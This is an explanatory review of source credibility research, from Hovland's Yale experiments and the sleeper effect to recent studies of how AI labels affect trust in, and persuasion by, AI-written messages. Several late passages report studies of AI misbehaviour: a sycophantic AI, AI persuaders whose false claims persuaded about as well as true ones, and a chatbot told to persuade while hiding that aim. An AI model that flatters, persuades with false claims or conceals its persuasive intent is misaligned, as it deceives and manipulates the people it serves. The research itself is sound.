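# Source credibility theory and trust in AI as a source of information

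## What the Yale researchers found about credible sources

Source credibility is the degree to which an audience believes that a source knows the truth and is trying to tell it. Aristotle treated a speaker's authority as a means of persuasion, but the experimental study of credibility dates largely from the late 1940s and early 1950s, when the psychologist Carl Hovland led a programme of research on attitude change at Yale University. Hovland's group gave people identical messages attributed to different sources and measured how much their opinions changed. Psychologists still use the programme's concepts, and some now apply them to AI systems that answer questions and argue for positions.

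Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley set out the standard definitions in *Communication and Persuasion* (1953). The field might not exist without this book, according to the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Psychology's *Persuasive Communication* (2022). They divided credibility into expertise and trustworthiness. Expertise, which they called "expertness", is the extent to which an audience sees a communicator as a source of valid assertions. Trustworthiness is the audience's confidence that the communicator means to pass on the assertions he considers most valid. Mualla (1986) quotes both definitions in *Message Variation and Source Credibility in Advertising*. An audience may, for example, rate a surgeon on a device maker's payroll high on expertise but low on trustworthiness.

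Trustworthiness and expertise are both perceptions, so a source can be credible and wrong. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) defined expertise more exactly, as the correlation people perceive between what a source reports and what later checking confirms. *The continued influence effect and situation models*, a 2026 paper on how people revise beliefs after a correction, still uses the two-part scheme. It defines credibility as a source's perceived willingness (trustworthiness) and capability (expertise) to give reliable information.

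In this research, persuasion means a measured change in opinion or choice towards the position a message argues for. This differs from how people rate the message or its author, since they can call an article unfair and still move towards its conclusion.

### The 1951 experiment

Hovland came to the question through wartime research with Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield on how US Army orientation films affected soldiers. They found that soldiers who thought a film was propaganda changed their opinions less. But those soldiers may have resisted all mass media, in which case their view of this particular source would not explain the difference. Hovland and Weiss (1951) avoided this problem in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* by choosing which source each reader saw.

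Hovland and Weiss studied students in an advanced history course at Yale. The students first filled in what looked like a general opinion survey. It included questions on four current controversies, scattered among many unrelated ones, and a long list of sources to rate for trustworthiness. Five days later the senior experimenter appeared as a guest lecturer and asked the class to read a booklet of four short articles, each with its supposed author or periodical named at the end. The booklet attributed two articles to sources the experimenters expected students to trust and two to sources they expected students to distrust. Hovland and Weiss had written two versions of the article on each topic, one arguing yes and one arguing no, from essentially the same facts. Either the trusted or the distrusted source could plausibly have written either version. After reading, the students answered opinion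 questions and took a factual quiz, and they did both again without warning four weeks later.

Attendance was optional, and 61 of the 223 students who supplied some data came to all three sessions. Each of the 61 read four articles, so the main analysis uses 244 readings, 122 for each type of source. In the table, net change is the percentage of readings after which the student had moved towards the article's position, minus the percentage after which the student had moved away.

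| Topic | High-credibility source (students who rated it trustworthy) | Low-credibility source (students who rated it trustworthy) | Net change, high | Net change, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of antihistamines without prescription | *New England Journal of Biology and Medicine* (94.7%) | A mass-circulation pictorial magazine (5.9%) | 22.6% | 13.3% |
| Feasibility of atomic submarines | The physicist Robert Oppenheimer (93.7%) | The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* (1.3%) | 36.0% | 0.0% |
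| Blame for the steel shortage | *Bulletin of National Resources Planning Board* (80.9%) | A right-wing newspaper columnist (17.0%) | 22.9% | −3.8% |
| Future of cinemas | *Fortune* magazine (89.2%) | A film-gossip columnist (21.2%) | 12.9% | 16.7% |
| All topics | | | 23.0% | 6.6% |

Overall, the same articles produced more than three times as much net opinion change when they were attributed to a trusted source. The effect varied widely by topic. The article on submarines changed many readers' opinions when attributed to Oppenheimer but produced no net change when attributed to *Pravda*. On the future of cinemas, the gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune*.

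Students scored almost the same on the quiz whether or not they trusted the source, correctly answering an average of 3.36 of four questions on articles from trusted sources and 3.26 on articles from distrusted ones. After four weeks, the scores were 2.58 and 2.67. The students had learned the content of the distrusted articles about as well but declined to accept it, which Hovland and Weiss described as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it". Students' judgements of the articles also varied with the source and their own prior opinions. Those who already agreed with an article and saw a trusted name under it considered its conclusion justified in 71.7% of cases, compared with 36.7% among those who did not already agree and saw a distrusted name.

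### Four weeks later

The best-known result is that the trusted sources had lost their advantage by the final session, within a month. Their net change had fallen from 23.0 percent (about 28 of 122 readings) to 12.3 percent (about 15). Net change for the distrusted sources had risen from 6.6 percent (about 8 readings) to 14.0 percent (about 17).

Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield had seen something similar in soldiers, whose opinions on some points had moved further nine weeks after a film than five days after it. They named this delayed rise the sleeper effect and attributed it to people forgetting the source of a message sooner than its content. A viewer rejects the film's argument at first because the army made it, later remembers only the argument, and then accepts it.

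Hovland and Weiss could check whether students had forgotten the sources, because they had asked them to name the author of each article. As the theory required, recall was poorest among students who had not initially shared the view of a distrusted source. Yet 55.3% of this group could name the source after four weeks, against 63.6% of the comparable group with a trusted source. Since most students had not forgotten, Hovland and Weiss moved to a weaker requirement, which later authors called dissociation. The person may still know who wrote the article, but when someone asks about atomic submarines, the arguments come to mind without *Pravda*, so the source no longer leads the person to reject them.

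The dissociation account implies that reminding people of the source should undo the effect. Herbert Kelman tested this in an experiment that he designed and ran in consultation with Hovland, according to the memoir *Carl Iver Hovland*. Just before asking for opinions again, Kelman and Hovland (1953) reminded part of their audience who the speaker had been. Among those reminded, the credible speaker regained the advantage over the suspect one. Forgetting alone could also explain that result, since a reminder helps people who have forgotten the speaker as well as those who have stopped connecting the speaker with the message. The recall figures from 1951 are therefore better evidence for dissociation.

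Hovland and Weiss listed several limits themselves: their 61 readers were all undergraduates, they were a captive audience, and they answered the same questions twice after reading. The study also had no neutral source for comparison, so the gap of 16.4 points might mean that a trusted name adds persuasion, that a distrusted name reduces it, or both. The design also cannot separate the two parts of credibility, expertise and trustworthiness. Oppenheimer knew far more about atomic engines than the editors of *Pravda*, and American students in 1951 also thought him far more honest. The survey asked only about trustworthiness, so we cannot tell how much of the result came from expertise.

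### Testing the sleeper effect

For two decades textbooks taught the sleeper effect while other laboratories struggled to reproduce it, partly because it was unclear what should count as one. Researchers came to distinguish two patterns, both involving a discounting cue, which is any information that gives people a reason to doubt a message, such as a suspect source or a disclaimer. In an absolute sleeper effect, people who received the cue agree with the message more later than they did at first, and their agreement rises more than that of people who never saw the message. In a relative sleeper effect, agreement with the doubted message only holds up better over time than agreement with the trusted one. It may fall less, stay steady, or rise no faster than among people who never saw the message.

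By this standard, the 1951 evidence is weaker than it looks. Hovland and Weiss had no control group that read nothing, and their significance test compared the shifts for trusted and distrusted sources. In *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) later computed the rise for the distrusted sources on each topic, and all four confidence intervals included zero.

Gillig and Greenwald (1974) ran seven tests with 656 people and found only the relative sleeper effect. A review published the year before had already advised researchers to give up on the sleeper effect. Charles Gruder and colleagues (1978) replied that most experiments had never created the right conditions for it. The message must be persuasive by itself, and the cue must fully cancel that persuasion at first. People must then stop connecting the cue with the message in memory while the message can still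 persuade them. One of the team's own experiments illustrates the need for full cancellation. A disclaimer eliminated the initial effect of a message about a four-day working week, and agreement later rose by 0.44 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of opinion within a group). A disclaimer on a message about turning at red lights left much of the initial persuasion in place, and agreement did not rise later.

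Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, then looked for a procedure that would produce the sleeper effect every time. They ran 16 computer-controlled experiments with 478 people, plus a replication of the Gruder study. The first four experiments named a low-credibility source at the top of the message and found no sleeper effect. Placing the cue later gave an effect of 0.31 in one experiment but 0.04 in a near-exact repetition. They settled on three requirements. People had to note the important arguments as they read, receive the discounting cue after the message, and rate the communicator's trustworthiness immediately after the cue. In the last experiment, with a delay of six weeks, the effect was 0.30 when the cue followed Gruder's original message and −0.08 when it came before.

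Because timing mattered, Pratkanis and colleagues proposed a third explanation, differential decay. They treated the message and the cue as two communications that push opinion in opposite directions. At first their effects are about equally strong, so opinion stays where it was. Information that arrives first tends to have a longer-lasting effect, so when the cue comes last, its effect fades sooner and the message's effect re-emerges. When the cue comes first, its effect lasts longer, and it may also stop people from taking the arguments seriously.

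Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets from earlier studies in a meta-analysis. On average, agreement rose over time by 0.08 standard deviations after a discounting cue and fell by 0.21 after a credible source. But agreement also rose by 0.08 among people who had seen no message. The literature as a whole therefore supports a relative sleeper effect but not an absolute one.

The average rise varied with the conditions. When the cue came after the message, and people had both the ability and the motivation to think about the arguments, the rise was about 0.25 and clearly exceeded the rise in the control groups. When the cue came before the message, the average change ranged from −0.06 to 0.02, regardless of people's ability or motivation. Memory seems to matter in the way the theories predicted, since in the 11 data sets that recorded whether people remembered the cue, the effect was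 larger where fewer of them did. Disclaimers produced a rise of 0.22 and suspect sources only 0.02, but some of this difference arose because the disclaimers always came after the message. When a suspect source also came after the message, the rise was still only 0.09, with a confidence interval from slightly below zero to 0.21.

The classic version of the story, in which a discredited speaker wins the audience over a month later, therefore has rather thin support. Readers usually see the name of a newspaper or an author before the article, and that order produces no sleeper effect. The effect is more likely when a correction or disclaimer follows a convincing message. The relative effect is better supported, and it matters in practice because a credible source loses much of its advantage. A more recent experiment, in *Source memory for advertisements*, fits this pattern. People found product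 claims less credible when a label marked them as advertising than when they came from product testers, and the gap was much smaller at a later test. However, the experiment measured ratings of the claims, not persuasion.

Kumkale and Albarracín also partly answered the question that Hovland and Weiss had left open about a neutral source. Messages with a credible source were no more persuasive than messages with no source named. They presume that readers take an unnamed source to be credible unless they learn otherwise. If so, naming a source matters mainly when it lacks credibility, because that makes the message less persuasive. The loss is limited, since people who received a message with a discounting cue agreed with it more than people who had seen no message, by 0.19 standard deviations immediately and 0.30 at the later test.

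### When the source matters most

The size of the credibility effect depends heavily on who is reading and what they already think. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo explained this in the 1980s with the elaboration likelihood model, in which "elaboration" means thinking about the arguments. People who are able and motivated to think about an issue take the central route. They weigh the arguments, and the attitudes they form tend to last. People who lack the time, knowledge or interest take the peripheral route and rely on whatever is easy to judge, such as whether the speaker is an expert. The attitudes they form this way fade sooner. The model also accounts for the unusual conditions under which the sleeper effect occurs, since people who never took in the arguments can't be persuaded by them once the cue has faded.

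The two routes can mix. *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion* describes how people who think hard about a message may read its arguments more generously when they come from an expert. The source then affects the result through the reader's own reasoning, so asking people to concentrate would not remove its influence.

Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility*, tested the basic prediction with 54 data sets, many of them also in the sleeper effect review. They subtracted the average persuasion under a low-credibility source from the average under a high-credibility source, then divided by the pooled standard deviation. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* reports that the result right after the message was 0.35 or 0.42, depending on the statistical model. At 0.35, the average person who heard from the high-credibility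 source agrees with the message more than about 64% of those who heard from the low-credibility source. Kumkale and colleagues left out experiments whose participants had not noticed any difference in credibility, so the result applies only when the credibility manipulation succeeded.

Kumkale and colleagues also wanted to settle a dispute. Petty's group held that people who cannot or will not think about a message rely on its source whether or not they already have an opinion. Critics held that this happens only when people are forming an opinion for the first time. Kumkale and colleagues separated studies on familiar controversies, such as abortion and gun control, from studies on invented products or obscure foreign disputes. They used prior knowledge of the subject, repetition of the message, and its relevance to the reader's own goals as indicators of ability and motivation. The results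 supported the critics, since low ability or motivation increased reliance on the source only among people who had no prior attitude and could not form one from the message itself. The source's extra influence also faded rapidly, over a delay that averaged about two weeks. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because no study of familiar controversies had participants who knew little or nothing about the subject.

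A source's name should therefore influence readers most when the subject is new to them, they see the message only once, and the stakes seem low. Many questions that people look up meet these conditions. When readers already hold a firm political opinion, that opinion and the content of the message should matter more than who is speaking.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns opinions, and credibility may affect behaviour differently. *How Effective Are Credible Sources in Changing Behavior?* (2026), a meta-analysis in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, examines behaviour separately, based on a search of six databases up to June 2024 for studies of what people did. In a field study, *Does source credibility matter for point-of-decision prompts?*, researchers put up signs in university residences that encouraged people to take the stairs, and credited the signs either to a doctor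 and the *New England Journal of Medicine* or to a student and Facebook. The source made no difference to stair use. The researchers suggest that residents may have trusted any sign that the university had allowed, or may never have noticed the attribution.

Researchers who study AI as a source disagree about which of these findings apply to it. Some think people discount what an AI tells them, much as the Yale students discounted *Pravda*. Others think people respond to the message and care little who or what produced it. Still others worry that people trust AI advice more than its accuracy warrants.

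## The case that people discount what an AI says

On the first view, an AI has a credibility problem as a source. People see it as less competent than a human expert, less honest, or less accountable for what it tells them, so a message should persuade them less when they learn that an AI wrote it. An AI label, which is a notice that an AI wrote a message or is the other party in a conversation, would then act as a discounting cue.

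*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) expresses this discount as a formula in a mathematical model of creators, viewers and an online platform. A viewer values AI-labelled content of quality v at f × v, where f is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects the viewer's worries about authenticity, bias and accountability. If the creator hid the use of AI and the platform caught it, a second factor, k, reduces the value further. The model assumes, for simplicity, that f is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its average viewer values labelled content at half its quality. Experiments find far smaller discounts in people's ratings.

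### Algorithm aversion

Psychologists have known since the 1950s that simple statistical formulas usually predict outcomes such as academic success or parole violations better than human experts, yet people often prefer the expert. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tried to explain why in *Algorithm Aversion*.

In their first study, 361 people played business school admissions officers and were asked to predict, from real past applications, how each applicant had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Before the main task, one group saw the model's predictions for 15 applicants alongside the true results. A second group made its own predictions and checked them against the true results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus, which was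 a dollar for each of ten predictions that came within five percentiles of the truth.

In five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, an algorithm outperformed people, but participants who had seen it perform were less confident in it and less likely to bet on it than those who had not. This was true even of participants who had seen it beat the human. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake, and they called the resulting reluctance to use algorithms "algorithm aversion".

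These experiments concern competence, since participants were betting on accuracy and had no reason to suspect that a formula for predicting grades would deceive them. The aversion also depended on seeing the model make errors. Researchers now often use "algorithm aversion" for people's reaction to an AI label, but the original finding does not imply that a label alone will lower trust before people have seen the AI make a mistake.

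### Ratings of labelled news and health messages

The best current evidence comes from experiments that vary the stated author of a text and ask readers to rate it. In *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*, Kim, Lee and Park combined 41 effect sizes from 31 studies of news. Readers rated both the source and the message as less credible when the news had an AI label than when it had a human label. Both differences were small but statistically significant. Wang and Huang (2024), in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, had already found slightly lower credibility ratings for machine authorship across 30 experiments.

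The two meta-analyses differ on when the penalty is largest. Kim and colleagues found a larger penalty when a human had actually written the articles, which suggests that readers were reacting to the label. Wang and Huang analysed readers' evaluations of the news separately from credibility and found that these evaluations fell more when a machine had written the news, so readers may also have been reacting to the prose.

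Neither overall result separates expertise from trustworthiness, but some individual experiments hint at which one readers doubt. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes one in which readers found AI-labelled articles less trustworthy but still rated them accurate and fair, so they seem to have doubted something other than competence. In another experiment it describes, however, AI labels on headlines lowered perceived accuracy, apparently because readers assumed the AI had worked without human supervision. Honesty also has more than one component. In *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025), people trusted human journalists more than AI journalists but thought the AI journalists less biased.

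Long, Oyewole and colleagues measured the two parts of credibility separately in *The Disclosure Dilemma*. In December 2024, they showed 1,500 US adults four real social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on low-controversy topics such as melanoma and strep throat. As far as the researchers knew, the CDC had not used AI to make them. Some participants saw a badge and caption stating that AI had generated or edited the post. Others saw no mention of AI, or a statement that the CDC had not used it. A final group saw unlabeled posts and then read that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for such posts and had chosen not to disclose it.

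The early label lowered the credibility of the posts by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, from about 6.2. It left the CDC's trustworthiness almost unchanged (−0.01), but late disclosure reduced it by 0.51. The CDC's perceived expertise fell by 0.19 across early and late disclosure combined, and Long and colleagues give no separate figures. People in the late group learned both that an AI had made the posts and that the CDC had hidden this, and the hiding probably explains more of their loss of trust. The trust they lost was also in an agency that used AI, not in an AI that answers questions itself.

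Other organisations may lose trust even when they are open about using AI. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations that disclosed their use of AI were trusted less because others saw them as less legitimate. The wording of the disclosure may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. Long and colleagues found that "edited by AI" did as much damage as "generated by AI". Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes an experiment in which readers found "AI-generated" messages less credible than "AI-assisted" ones.

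Long and colleagues also found that people learned less from posts with an early label. They reported a 17% loss, but their statistical model implies 17% lower odds of answering a quiz question correctly, which is a drop of roughly two or three percentage points at the average score of 6.3 out of 8. The badge itself probably did not distract people, since those who saw a similar badge denying the use of AI learned as much as those who saw none. The Yale students, by contrast, had learned about as much from sources they distrusted as from sources they trusted.

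### Health advice from a nurse or an AI

Comparing an AI directly with a clinician produces a larger gap. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) had 1,502 US adults read conversations in which a fictional patient asked for advice from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. The three conversations were about diet and cholesterol, chest pain, and egg freezing. The first two rows of the table cover the diet and chest pain conversations, and the last two cover participants' overall impression of the adviser.

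| Average rating | Human nurse | "AI nurse" | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1–5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Whether the patient should take it (1–4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the source (1–7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |
| Benevolence of the source (1–7) | 5.39 | 4.76 | 4.81 |

The benevolence scale measured whether participants thought the source was trustworthy, unbiased and likely to tell the whole truth, which is close to trustworthiness as the Yale group defined it. Participants therefore considered the AI sources both less competent and less honest than the human nurse, to a similar degree. The "AI nurse" scored 0.58 standard deviations lower than the human on competence and 0.50 lower on benevolence. Both AIs still scored above the midpoint of 4, so people trusted them less than a nurse but did not distrust them. The content of the advice mattered about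 as much as its source. Participants rated accurate but counterintuitive advice 0.34 points less credible than intuitive advice, whoever gave it.

The discount also varied with people's medical scepticism, which Landrum and colleagues measured using statements such as "home remedies are often better than those prescribed by a doctor". More sceptical participants rated the "AI nurse" as more competent, although the correlation was only 0.18, and the human nurse as less benevolent, with a correlation of −0.13. Scepticism had no clear relationship with ratings of ChatGPT or of the human nurse's competence. These exploratory analyses suggest that some people who doubt doctors may be more open to an AI that seems medically specialised, but they don't show that such people trust AI in general.

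Researchers in Germany found a similar gap in February 2024, when 1,059 adults read the same information about nanoparticles in sunscreen from either a chatbot or a scientist. On a seven-point scale that combined expertise, integrity and goodwill, the scientist scored 5.64 and the chatbot 5.11. The researchers had predicted the reverse because they expected people to see a machine as more objective, but participants thought the scientist was more objective.

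Like Hovland and Weiss, neither team included a neutral source, so part of the gap may reflect extra trust in the nurse or scientist rather than distrust of the AI. Long and colleagues compared labelled posts with unlabelled ones, which better isolates distrust of the AI, and found a smaller gap.

Experiments can also separate the effect of the label from the effect of the text. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 142 people health information from either professionals or a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and sometimes swapped the labels. People trusted the AI's text more than the professionals' text, but they trusted text labeled as human more than text labeled as AI, so the discount came from the label. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), much of the discount came from the text. Participants rated expert advice above AI advice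 on nine of ten dimensions, they could still tell the two apart without labels, and accurate labels added little. People may therefore rate AI advice lower because of how it reads, even when they don't know an AI wrote it.

### Labels and disclaimers on chatbots

The penalty is harder to find when people are already dealing with a chatbot. In an earlier experiment, the German researchers showed 508 adults a conversation with a chatbot. Half also saw a disclaimer that its data sources were unknown and its answers might be poor. The disclaimer did not significantly affect how trustworthy participants found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. In a later check, 55% of participants failed to remember the disclaimer, but excluding them did not change the result.

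*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) similarly reports that people who saw an AI label rated the chatbot about as warm, and about as manipulative, as people who saw no label. Inattention cannot explain this result, because 97.8% of the people who saw the label remembered it. People who know they are talking to a chatbot probably learn nothing new from a notice that it is an AI.

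A more specific warning does lower ratings. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and a sycophantic AI, one that tells users what they want to hear. A plain AI label changed none of the ratings, but a warning about sycophancy lowered moral trust in the AI by 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. These measures roughly match trustworthiness and expertise, so the warning lowered both, perhaps trustworthiness slightly more.

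### Labels on true and false texts

Regulators and platforms often promote AI labels as a protection against misinformation. To provide that protection, a label should lower belief in false texts without changing belief in true ones. Lin and Zhang (2026) found the opposite in *Visible sources and invisible risks*. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, write eight posts about food and disease in the style of the Chinese platform Weibo, four true and four false. Each of 433 Chinese participants rated the credibility of all eight on a five-point scale, with a red AI label on a random selection of the posts.

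The label lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 points. It raised the credibility of false posts by about 0.71 points, according to the coefficients of Lin and Zhang's model. Participants rated true posts about 0.84 points above false ones when neither was labelled, but rated the two about the same when both were. Participants with more negative attitudes to AI marked down the labelled true posts more.

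Lin and Zhang suggest that the label made readers think of machines as objective, which made false claims that sounded factual more credible, while true explanations lost credibility because they lacked a human expert. They did not test this explanation. They also asked only one question about how reliable each post was, so their results can't separate doubts about competence from doubts about honesty. The rise in credibility for false posts needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because the study used only eight posts and one national audience, and the headline experiment in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* found that labels lowered belief in true and false headlines alike. A regulator wouldn't want that uniform drop either, since an AI label only identifies the author of a text, and AI systems write both true and false ones.

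### Lower ratings without changed opinions

Nearly all the evidence for the discount view consists of ratings, and a lower rating does not show that a message persuaded fewer people. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, measured both an article's perceived accuracy and readers' support for the policy it discussed. They gave 3,861 British adults from a random sample of the population a news article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. For half of them, the article ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated it. The notice lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy. Support for the policy differed by only 0.02 points between the two groups.

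The accuracy penalty was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, so part of it may reflect unfamiliarity with the technology in 2024, when Wang and colleagues ran the experiment. The result for support is harder to interpret because the experiment had no comparison group that read no article, so it could not show whether the articles changed anyone's opinion. If they didn't, there was no persuasive effect for the label to reduce.

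*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* avoids this problem by measuring how far people's support for a policy moved during a conversation with a chatbot. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without an AI label and by 13.1 points with one.

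## The case that the message matters more than its source

Researchers who measure how far a text moves people's opinions, as well as how people rate it, have often concluded that an AI persuades through the information it supplies. On this view, telling people that the source is an AI should have little effect on how much their opinions move. Readers may think less of a text when they learn that an AI wrote it and still find its facts convincing.

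### Labels on written arguments

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They gave 1,601 Americans a text arguing for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the texts in June 2024, and the researchers corrected factual errors by hand and ran the experiment in July. They told one group that the text came from an expert AI model, another that it came from a policy expert, and a third nothing about its source. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

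Support rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label, and 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label. Neither difference was statistically significant. Disbelief in the labels can't explain this, because 94.6% of people who saw the AI label believed it, as did 89.3% of those who saw the human label. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the text was, although other experiments had found that AI labels lowered perceived accuracy. The results may differ because both labels claimed expertise, and the word "expert" may have offset doubts that a plain AI label would have raised.

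The experiment was large enough to rule out a big effect but not a small one. The confidence interval for the AI label compared with no label runs from −1.73 to +1.96 points, so the label could have reduced the average shift by up to about 18%. Older participants, however, moved about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human one.

Gallegos and colleagues picked policies on which few people had firm opinions. Earlier persuasion research suggests that a source should matter most in such cases, so a label that makes little difference to opinions on college athletes' pay would probably make even less difference to opinions on abortion or gun control.

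Labels reduce belief more when they undermine the evidence itself. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on posts with AI-generated images lowered belief in the posts' core claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph persuades partly because it seems to record a real event, and a label removes that reason to believe it. The persuasiveness of a written argument depends much less on who produced it.

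### When people take the AI for a human

A label may also do little in a conversation because people can tell that they are talking to an AI. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tried to disguise the AI from some of their 955 participants by calling it an "expert", and told others that it was an AI. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that experts reject, and GPT-4o argued against it over two rounds of chat. Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by 10 points out of 100 and confidence in the other beliefs by 5, with no significant difference between the two labels.

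The deception only partly worked. In the expert group, 45% later clearly described their partner as human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Belief change was similar whether people thought they had talked to a human or an AI, but this comparison is weaker than the randomised one because participants reached those conclusions themselves.

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) did find that the supposed source made a difference. They recruited people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and had Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, argue against a COVID-19 conspiracy theory that each person believed. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when people knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee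 social worker. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral, which statistically accounted for much of the gap. Neutrality is part of trustworthiness, so the result suggests that people doubted the AI's motives more than its knowledge.

However, Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people in the human-label group, about a third of it, because they doubted that their partner was human, and those who remained may have been easier to persuade. The AI also wrote in a casual, human-like style under both labels, which may have seemed odd to people who knew it was an AI. An AI label may therefore make messages on sensitive health topics less persuasive, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and the AI in this experiment still persuaded people who knew what it was.

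### Why AI arguments persuade

If AI's persuasive power does not come from its identity, it must come from something in the conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) investigated what that might be in four experiments with 6,923 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, participants discussed a UK policy by text with either a human or an AI. The researchers instructed the AI models to persuade by providing information and paid the best human persuaders bonuses of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with people who chatted about something non-political, and how much further the AI moved it.

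| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions and chose the policies themselves. During coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised it by 6.6 pence.

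AI's lead over skilled human persuaders seems to be recent. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies identified by May 2025 and found no overall difference between AI and humans, although individual results varied widely.

Hackenburg and colleagues attributed the AI's lead to the amount of information it gave. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. The limit cut the checkable factual claims in an average AI conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants rated the limited AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. These two ratings fell by nearly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment or of feeling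 understood by the AI.

The number of claims also predicted how persuasive humans were. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims per conversation explained 89% of the variation in average persuasion. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

This correlation doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. Nobody randomly assigned how many claims each persuader made, and groups that made more claims also differed in skill, speed and word count. The limit on the AI changed its word count, delay and number of claims at once. With only 13 averages, any other trait that rises with the number of claims could produce a similar fit.

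Even if the claims cause the persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't show how. Each claim might persuade people a little more, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People might also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing them. In the elaboration likelihood model, the number of arguments would then be a peripheral cue, like a speaker's reputation, and the AI would be persuading people more through that number than through the content of the arguments.

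*Just the Facts* (2026) offers better evidence of cause because its experiments varied what the AI could say. An AI that had to argue against conspiracy theories without evidence or reasoned counterarguments was much less effective. An AI that supplied relevant facts without being told to persuade reduced belief by 11.6 points, about as much as the standard version. When told to be brief, the AI gave answers roughly half as long but very probably kept at least half of its effect. For conspiracy beliefs, at least, facts seem to matter more than length or an explicit aim to persuade.

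Claims need not be true to persuade, however. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, false claims were about as strongly associated as true ones with persuasion and with the feeling of having learned a lot. Counting only accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than counting all of them (R² = 0.75). Whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up was barely related to the share of the partner's claims that were false (r = 0.05). People who can't check claims themselves would ordinarily rely on the source's credibility. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was human or AI, so their experiments can't show whether knowing would have made people more careful.

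### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

The main qualification to this view comes from *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, in which Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr found that an AI label did not reduce persuasion. In late July 2026, they had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued on behalf of a campaign for one of 60 policies. The chatbot was instructed to persuade people with facts and to keep that goal secret. One group saw no notice, and a second saw an AI label on a card before the chat and on a banner during it. A third group saw the label plus an intent disclosure, which is a notice of what an AI has been instructed to persuade people of, and how. The disclosure named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions, and revealed that it had been told not to mention its aim.

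| Notice | Average rise in support for the policy (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and intent disclosure | 6.3 |

The results rule out all but a small effect of the label in either direction. Afterwards, 98% of the people who saw no notice said they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of them wrongly remembered seeing a label. The intent disclosure, by contrast, halved the rise in support. People who saw it thought of more counterarguments and found the chatbot colder and more manipulative, but did not become significantly angrier.

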